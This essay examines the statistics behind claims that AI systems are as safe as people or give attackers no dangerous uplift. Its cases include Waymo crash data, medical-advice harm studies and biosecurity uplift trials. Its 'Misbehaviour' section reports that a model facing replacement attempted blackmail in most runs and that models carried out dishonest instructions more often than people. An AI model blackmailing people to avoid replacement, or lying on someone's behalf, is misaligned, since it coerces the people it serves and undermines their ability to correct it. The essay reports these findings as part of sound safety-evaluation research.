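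Compliance with CONSORT-AI is poor. Woolley and colleagues cite a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care. None of the trials met all of the checklist's requirements, though many predate it. Even basic facts can be unclear in trial registries. In *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers and GPT-5.5 classified 100 records from ClinicalTrials.gov. They agreed that 85 of the trials used AI, but disagreed about whether anyone interacted with it in 23 of those 85.

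The checklists also apply to only a small part of the evidence. In one count that Woolley and colleagues cite, 39 of 11,839 articles on AI in clinical practice included randomised trials. MIRA's comparison with physicians was not a randomised trial, so CONSORT did not strictly apply to it.

For general-purpose models, the checklists leave out much that determines the result. The AI items date from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, when a medical AI was usually a program with one input and one output. They don't specifically cover the full prompt, the number of attempts, the limits on computation or the other configurations that the team tried, so a team could complete every item without disclosing that its score was the best of ten tries. They also don't cover whether the test cases could have been in the training data, how the team scored refusals, or whether a language model marked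 the answers. Even the version can be ambiguous, because OpenAI released several models under the name GPT-4o.

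## Claims that AI is as safe as people

Even a fully reported comparison usually rests on an average score, and people and an AI with the same average can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that nurses on a telephone advice line and an AI each take 10,000 calls and each give wrong advice on 500 of them. Both are right 95% of the time, but five of the nurses' mistakes put a caller in hospital, compared with 25 of the AI's. A claim of equal safety depends on those few calls, and a study of ordinary size will include few of them, if any. In a test of 500 calls, this AI would have a 29% chance of putting nobody in hospital.

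### The rule of three

A simple formula shows how much a clean record is worth. If each trial has a chance p of causing harm and the trials are independent, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The statistician Hanley published this rule of three in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon. After 300 trials without harm, the true rate could still be 1%. If people cause the harm once in 1,000 trials, an AI needs 3,000 clean trials to show that it is no worse. If it causes harm once during the test, it needs about 4,700.

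The trials must be independent. A team that runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 results, but if the model always behaves the same way in the same scenario, the team has only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of 10%.

The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate. Suppose that surgeons harm 0.8% of patients and a surgical AI has harmed none of 300, which puts the bound at about 1%. A hospital that treated 1% as the AI's rate would reject it, although nothing in the data suggests that it is worse than the surgeons. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a cautious figure in later decisions can backfire. They recommend combining the data with what is already known. That works well for a new version of a familiar operation, but for a new kind of AI, the developer and its critics may disagree about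 what is known.

### RAND's driving calculation

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover this many miles without a death:

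n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

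The 275 million miles are a minimum. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million. If they really cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a study needs more than 11 billion miles to have 80% power to show that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test might need fewer. By their formula, a margin that allowed 20% more deaths than human drivers cause would reduce the 11 billion to about 2.8 billion, because it doubles the distance between the cars' true rate and the limit.

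"Driving to Safety" concluded that nobody could prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before sale. It also warned that the human death rate they would be compared with was changing, having fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Companies have since put driverless taxis on the road anyway and accumulated miles with passengers on board.

### Waymo's crashes

Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the longest public record. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure.

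A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million of these miles, by Kusano and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, found large reductions in crashes and injuries. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. American insurers fund the IIHS. In the table, a rate ratio below 1 means that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile.

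| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
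| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, and the low end of the interval is a 60% reduction. The abstract also reports that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but that interval includes no difference. Three crashes are too few to support any conclusion about cyclists. In the larger record, Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, where it would expect 65 from human drivers.

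These results are for one company's cars. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hail drivers, whereas Cruise had significantly more. The claim that "self-driving cars are safer than people" therefore omits the most important part of the estimand, the company whose cars are being compared. Researchers can make this mistake without noticing. An obvious way to find driverless cars in federal crash reports is to select reports with no listed operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that this returns 455 crashes by Waymo and one by anyone else. It leaves out driverless Cruise cars because Cruise had listed a remote operator for them.

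### How researchers build the human benchmark

The human data need as much care as the AI data, starting with which roads to include. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years that IIHS studied, so both IIHS and Waymo leave freeways out of the human data. Some streets within a city are also more dangerous than others. Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area.

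The choice of benchmark seems to matter most in San Francisco. Human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in IIHS's. Waymo also adds unreported crashes, but that explains only a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers against its own benchmark and 76% fewer in the IIHS study, where it has only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive is reasonable if they are mostly in the busy centre, but it depends on a statistical model of where crashes happen. The two benchmarks also cover different years and areas, so the adjustment may not explain the whole gap.

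A taxi fleet can also stop when conditions are bad. A related headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars had trouble with floods. The human benchmark still includes people who drive through a flood. Weather probably explains little of the overall difference, though, since only 5% of the human crashes in the IIHS study and 3% of Waymo's happened on wet roads.

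People also don't report all their crashes. American regulators estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report every one. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury-crash rate upwards. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

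Teoh and colleagues object that adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total assumes those crashes resemble the minor ones that Waymo reports. They instead read 736 crash reports from all the driverless car companies, asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and kept the 159 (22%) for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". This judgement is subjective, and they think it errs against the AI, because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they marked "yes". But police were also involved in 16% of those they marked "no". Their percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, 13% more than the number they kept. Adding 13% to Waymo's crashes would raise the overall ratio from 0.32 to 0.36, which would not change the conclusion.

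The definition of a crash also differs between self-driving cars and human drivers. Operators like Waymo have to report any contact that allegedly causes damage, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. California and Texas expect drivers to report property damage only above $1,000. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which both kinds of record capture fairly well. IIHS points out that this leaves far fewer crashes to analyze.

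Injury comparisons have a separate bias, because a driverless car may be empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison. Jang estimated the effect using driverless cars from all operators. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, the ratio of 0.19 in the table would become about 0.30. Kusano and colleagues argue that having fewer people exposed to injury is a real benefit. Teoh and colleagues accept this but add that the benefit could disappear if robotaxis increased traffic.

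Counting towed cars, by contrast, would make the AI's crashes look worse than they were. In Jang's data, only the self-driving car needed a tow in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle did in 159. But fleet operators tow any car that can't continue by itself, even after a slight knock to a sensor.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. It is the right comparison for measuring the effect of robotaxis on today's roads, but a careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The second figure rules out old cars as the explanation, but that group still includes bad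 drivers.

### Which severities the data can settle

Minor crashes are common, so estimating their rates takes fewer miles than estimating the rates of rarer crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point when the company had only 6.1 million test miles, and added that large differences take fewer miles to detect than small ones. The next table shows which conclusions the 271.3 million miles can now support. Its counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

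| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

No plausible error in the benchmark would reverse the result for injuries and airbag deployments. There were only three serious crashes, but that is so far below the benchmark's 58 that the reduction is still at least 85% if the benchmark is right.

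The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo reported no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it estimated that human drivers would have had 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record, so the "100%" reduction on the company's page does little to show that its cars are safer in Atlanta.

It is not settled whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so about 1.1 would have been expected, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been almost three times the human rate. At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected in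 271.3 million miles, but Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show how many of its three serious crashes were fatal. If at most one was, the record would be good evidence of a lower death rate. If all three were, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having three or fewer fatal crashes.

### Harmful medical advice

Medical AI has no comparable record of harm per case, so researchers ask experts how much harm its advice could do. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases. The cases came from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Errors included both harmful recommendations and failures to make important ones.

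In the first version of the study, the worst of 31 language models made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions, such as failing to suggest a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. As a baseline, the team scored a reply that only ever offered reassurance. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model. But the weakest models made more severe errors in total, about 40 across the 100 cases compared with 29 for the reassuring reply. Whether the weakest models are safer than reassurance alone therefore depends on whether one counts cases or errors.

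Scores on other tests predicted safety poorly. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on a test of difficult science questions and 0.64 with a ranking based on users' votes, so each accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety between models. Scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, had no significant correlation with safety.

Wu and colleagues had ten internists answer 30 of the cases with their usual references but without AI. The best of the 31 models scored 9.7 points higher than the internists on an overall safety score (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 12.5), and the worst scored 19.2 points lower. Choosing the best model after seeing the scores somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The internists were also answering questions that another doctor had thought needed a specialist.

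A later version tested 101 physicians, with and without AI, on a score that combines helpful and harmful recommendations. AI assistance improved their plans. Neither comparison gives the share of cases in which physicians made a severe error, so the 22.2% can't be compared with a human rate. The automatic grader in the later version also tended to mark actions as omitted when an answer implied them but did not state them, which may penalise brief answers. The team describes its harm rates as indicators for these cases, not as rates of harm to real patients.

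### When every copy makes the same mistake

Even if an AI and doctors caused severe harm equally often, the AI could harm many more patients at once. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each see one patient who takes the same unusual pair of drugs, and that the chance of a fatal prescription is 1%, whether a doctor or an AI writes it. The average is ten deaths in both cases. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, the actual number will probably be close to ten, and more than 25 deaths would be extremely unlikely. If every clinic uses the same AI, and the AI either knows about the danger or doesn't, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 1,000 patients do.

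Most real situations lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two clinics' mistakes, the standard deviation of the number of deaths is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

If each of 1,000 clinics has a 1% risk of a mistake, the standard deviation of the number of clinics with a mistake is about 3 when the correlation between clinics (ρ) is 0, 32 when ρ is 0.1 and 99 when ρ is 1. Doctors' mistakes are correlated too, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, so a fair comparison needs ρ for both AI and doctors.

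Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about models. They made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, and results for versions of the same case correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. Eleven versions of a case therefore contained about as much information as one or two unrelated cases. Some of this correlation must come from cases that are hard for everyone. Teams of models from different companies also did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work, which suggests that different models make partly different mistakes. Neither result shows how often different doctors make the same mistake.

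Waymo's cars also share their software, and the floods in Atlanta stopped the whole service. The confidence intervals above treat crashes as independent, so they don't account for a future update that introduces the same fault into every car. Shared software also lets one correction reach the entire fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash doesn't pass the lesson on to other drivers. A company can limit the harm from a faulty update by sending each update to 1% of its cars first.

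### Misbehaviour

Developers also test whether models lie, break rules or sabotage their work, but these tests seldom include people. For example, in Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and it attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Anthropic compared the model with other models but didn't give office workers the same choice, so the experiment can't show whether the model was more dangerous than an employee about to lose their job.

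AI can be tested against a human comparator. In experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, people and language models received instructions to report results on someone else's behalf, sometimes dishonestly. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than the people did. The comparison is fair for small lies because both groups had the same instructions and the same opportunity to lie.

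A trial comparing AI with people is harder to arrange for serious misconduct. Volunteers know that they won't be dismissed, and a model may also detect that it is being tested. Company records of fraud and sabotage cannot replace such a trial because they leave out undiscovered cases, just as police records leave out unreported crashes.

Without a human comparator, researchers can still report how often a model misbehaves in stated scenarios, whether a new version misbehaves less than the old one, and how high the true rate could be. They can't say the model is as trustworthy as an employee. Even a low upper bound may not be enough, because a model can do far more work than a person. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. By the rule of three, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 0.3%, so a firm that gives the model a million tasks a day could have 3,000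 incidents a day. To rule out an average of more than one a day, the firm would need three million tests without an incident, and the tests would have to resemble the model's real work.

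## Claims that AI adds no dangerous capability

Even an AI model that doesn't misbehave can cause harm by helping someone who wants to cause it. Developers test new models for this "uplift", which usually means how much more an attacker could achieve with the model than with the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word suggests an improvement and doesn't specify an estimand, the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate. For example, two teams can both report "no uplift" when one measured answers to written questions and the other measured laboratory work.

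### How the burden of proof turns round

The claim that a model gives attackers no meaningful help has the form of a non-inferiority test with the direction reversed. Let p_T be the success rate of people with the AI, p_C that of people without it, and M the smallest uplift that would be unacceptable. The developer has to reject the hypothesis that

p_T − p_C ≥ M

so the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference must lie below M. The same rule works for the ratio p_T/p_C. Until the data rule out an uplift of M, nobody has shown that the model is safe in this respect.

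Many teams test for any difference and treat a non-significant result as evidence that the model adds no dangerous capability. Suppose that 4 of 25 people complete a task with the model and 2 of 25 without it. The difference is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +26 percentage points, so the model could still raise the success rate substantially.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first model in November, describes a trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The median score was zero in both groups, and the difference was not significant. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift. However, medians of zero suggest that the tasks were too hard to reveal a difference. Even if none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.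 Comparing two models also can't show how much either one helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

Even a large study can put the burden of proof on the people who suspect danger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an Amazon model with 527 non-specialist participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants wrote plans with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with it. The team declares "material uplift" only if the gain on some measure is significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold when people start with the model and when they use it to revise an earlier plan.

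These rules protect well against false alarms but can miss real gains. Suppose the true gain on one measure is exactly 10% of the scale in both comparisons. The observed gain will fall below 10% about half the time in each, so if the two results are independent, it will reach 10% in both only about a quarter of the time. Testing many measures gives a dangerous model more chances to cross the threshold, but a model that stays below it may still have a true uplift above 10%. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in one of the four domains. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filter, and a retest found no result above the threshold.

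### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early study of this kind. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly split each group into two arms of 25. One arm could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other only the internet. Participants completed five research tasks, and blinded expert graders scored their answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse questions, while the students used the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals, so the two results are for different treatments.

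OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the team corrected for all five measures, five tasks and two groups, the significance threshold was 0.001 instead of 0.05. According to a footnote, a single uncorrected test of total accuracy would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called that footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that a Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious one, that people are more accurate with the model. He also pointed out that a study with 25 people per arm cannot prove the absence of an effect. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that the public criticism centered on the Bonferroni correction, and also asked whether statistical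 significance was the only thing to consider.

Marcus was right about the correction, as reversing the burden of proof shows. To declare a model safe on several measures, a developer needs the upper end of the interval to lie below the margin on every measure, which, as with composite endpoints, requires no correction. Correcting anyway would widen the intervals to include larger uplifts, making safety harder to show. In OpenAI's study, the correction made safety easier to claim only because a non-significant result counted as reassuring.

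The footnote also allows a rough estimate of the largest uplift the study could not rule out. If it refers to the experts' average gain of 0.88 points and a one-sided 5% test, the standard error was at most about 0.52, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at most about 1.9 points out of ten. Whether a gain of nearly two points is "mild" depends on where the margin is set, and OpenAI said nobody yet knew what increase would be dangerous. It also acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects and that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

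Marcus himself overstates the evidence in places. He stressed that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, versus one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur by chance about 17% of the time, and he had picked this task from five. He also compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a GPT-4 group that happened to be stronger could produce all five gains.

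### Active Site's laboratory trial

Written answers are a surrogate for what people can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that stood in for the steps of reconstructing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked on their devices and on the network. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

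The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The largest uplift consistent with this result is therefore 2.62-fold. For example, AI might raise novices' chance of success from 4% to 10.5%. The trial tested superiority, and the team had assumed in planning it that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few succeeded in either arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Read as a non-inferiority test, it rules out a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one.

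Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results. It predicted a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. On one core task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The team's conclusion that AI did not "substantially" increase completion is sound if "substantially" means by a factor of more than about 2.6.

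The effect was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices worked on biology tasks at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and the lower end of that interval is about as high as the upper end of Active Site's. The participants and tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason not to predict laboratory results from written ones, or the reverse.

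Active Site's result also applies only to the models it tested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. One explanation for the null result had been that people learn laboratory skills through practice and cannot learn them from a chatbot, in which case the result would also hold for later models. If incorrect advice was part of the reason, better models may remove that obstacle.

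### Controls with AI and users without skill

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. Several of the problems the researchers described tend to make uplift look smaller, which in this kind of test makes the AI look safer.

Participants in the control arm can often use AI anyway. One researcher expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where people who don't get the drug probably can't obtain it elsewhere. Suppose a model raises success from 10% to 30%, and a quarter of the control arm secretly uses it. The control arm then succeeds 15% of the time, and a threefold uplift looks like a twofold one. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 controls admitted to occasional use of AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used it without saying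 so. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested blocking AI on participants' devices, monitoring its use, and offering an amnesty after the study to those who admit using it.

Even without cheating, the right control condition is hard to choose, because search engines and other everyday tools now include AI. Comparing a new model with the AI-free internet measures the total effect of AI, while comparing it with existing models measures only what the new one adds. The second comparison can hide a growing danger. If each of four successive models raises an attacker's chance of success 1.4-fold, each increase may look tolerable, but together they raise it 3.8-fold. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, and it is the same process as bio-creep in drug trials.

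The model can also change during a study. One researcher noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests though its name had not changed, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison can remain fair if an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same time, but the study then estimates the effect of a changing system. Active Site chose to add new models as they came out. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the study ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the result provides little evidence about either model.

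People also differ in their skill with AI. An interviewee at an AI company said that a complete novice might gain little from a model today but succeed with it after six months of learning. Suppose that everyone has a 10% chance of success without AI, and that AI raises this to 50% for skilled users and doesn't help anyone else. If a fifth of the participants are skilled, the average rises only to 18%, but an attacker who has practised would have a 50% chance. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the models to examine. However, participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the team could check this.

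One interviewee wished that studies would separate how well people use AI now from how well they will use it after several years of practice. Trials measure current use, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about later use. Researchers can narrow the gap by training participants for longer and giving them better tools, though they can't reproduce methods that nobody has invented yet. The same interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm does not rule out uplift on others.

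### METR's developer trials

METR has had people refuse to be in a control arm, which is the most extreme problem a control arm can have. It studies programmers partly because their speed with AI affects how fast AI could accelerate AI research. In its early 2025 trial, described above, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, which rules out any average speed-up on those tasks.

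In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, 57 developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). At the favourable ends of these intervals, the returning developers would work about 1.6 times as fast with AI and the new ones about 1.2 times as fast.

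METR considers these figures unreliable because more developers than before declined to take part, not wanting to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said "my head's going to explode" if he did too much the old way. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

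Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 5% on 60% of tasks and by 50% on the rest. The average saving is 23%, but if the developer submits only the tasks with the 5% saving, the measured saving will be 5%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because the developer leaves out the other tasks before it takes place. METR therefore treats its estimate as a likely lower bound on the speed-up, so the true effect could exceed even the upper ends of the intervals.

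Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The slowdown may therefore apply only to tasks that developers were willing to do with or without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweighted the later data to represent the missing tasks and developers, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 6% to about 20%. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a best estimate.

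METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and having the researchers choose the tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, but then even more of the enthusiastic users might refuse to join. As more people come to depend on AI, studies of misuse face the same difficulty. If the only volunteers are people who are happy to do without AI, the trial will tend to miss the people AI helps most.

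### Two errors and their costs

A developer who wrongly declares a model safe may help someone cause a disaster, while one who wrongly restricts a model denies useful answers to students and scientists, most of whom mean no harm. The right margin and error rates depend on how someone weighs these harms.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, mild corrections for multiple comparisons, and equivalence tests whenever a result is not significant. Its example of that smallest uplift is fivefold, which seems high for a catastrophic risk.

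*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. If a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, with 5% succeeding without AI and 25% with it, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. For an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, the extra 0.4 points amount to 400 expected deaths a year. These are opinions, and the same group had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it in a trial where the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. But anyone who accepts the estimate and finds 400 deaths too many needs a margin well below five.

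A stricter margin requires a much larger trial. The table gives rough trial sizes, assuming a 6.6% success rate without AI, a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the model safe when its true effect equals the margin, and 90% power.

| Uplift to rule out | People per arm if AI has no effect | People per arm if the true uplift is 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 115 | 155 |
| Twofold | 620 | 1,980 |
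| 1.5-fold | 1,810 | 53,000 |

Active Site's trial had about 76 people per arm and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). Requiring every developer to rule out a 1.5-fold uplift through such a trial would in practice prohibit new models, dangerous or not. Someone who puts more weight on access would therefore defend a fivefold margin, or restrict a model only after a trial had shown a harmful uplift with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. They could add that a small uplift matters less when success is rare and an attacker faces many other obstacles.

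The disagreement can be stated exactly. Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that the uplift is unacceptable. If C_s is the cost of wrongly declaring the model safe and C_r the cost of wrongly restricting it, restriction has the lower expected cost when

q > C_r / (C_r + C_s)

Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as restricting a safe one would restrict a model if the chance that it is dangerous were above about 1%. For someone who thinks it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Active Site's pooled interval implies roughly a 13% chance that the uplift on a typical task was more than twofold. If both people count uplift above twofold as dangerous, the first would restrict those models and the second would release them, based on the same data.

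The choice between a ratio and a difference also affects error rates. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, and when nobody succeeds without AI, they treat it as infinite and as a sign of a new capability. In a small study, this will often be a false alarm. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI and each arm has 25 people, there is a 20% chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds and at least one person in the AI arm does. Reporting the difference and its interval as well would show that such a result is weak evidence of a new capability.

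A developer can accept more uncertainty when it can correct a mistake. The same senior author proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for models released in between. If a trial finds a dangerous uplift, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. He warns that this does not work for irreversible releases. Once a company has published a model's weights, as Reflection AI did with Beam, other people can keep and run their own copies, so the model should meet the stricter margin before release.
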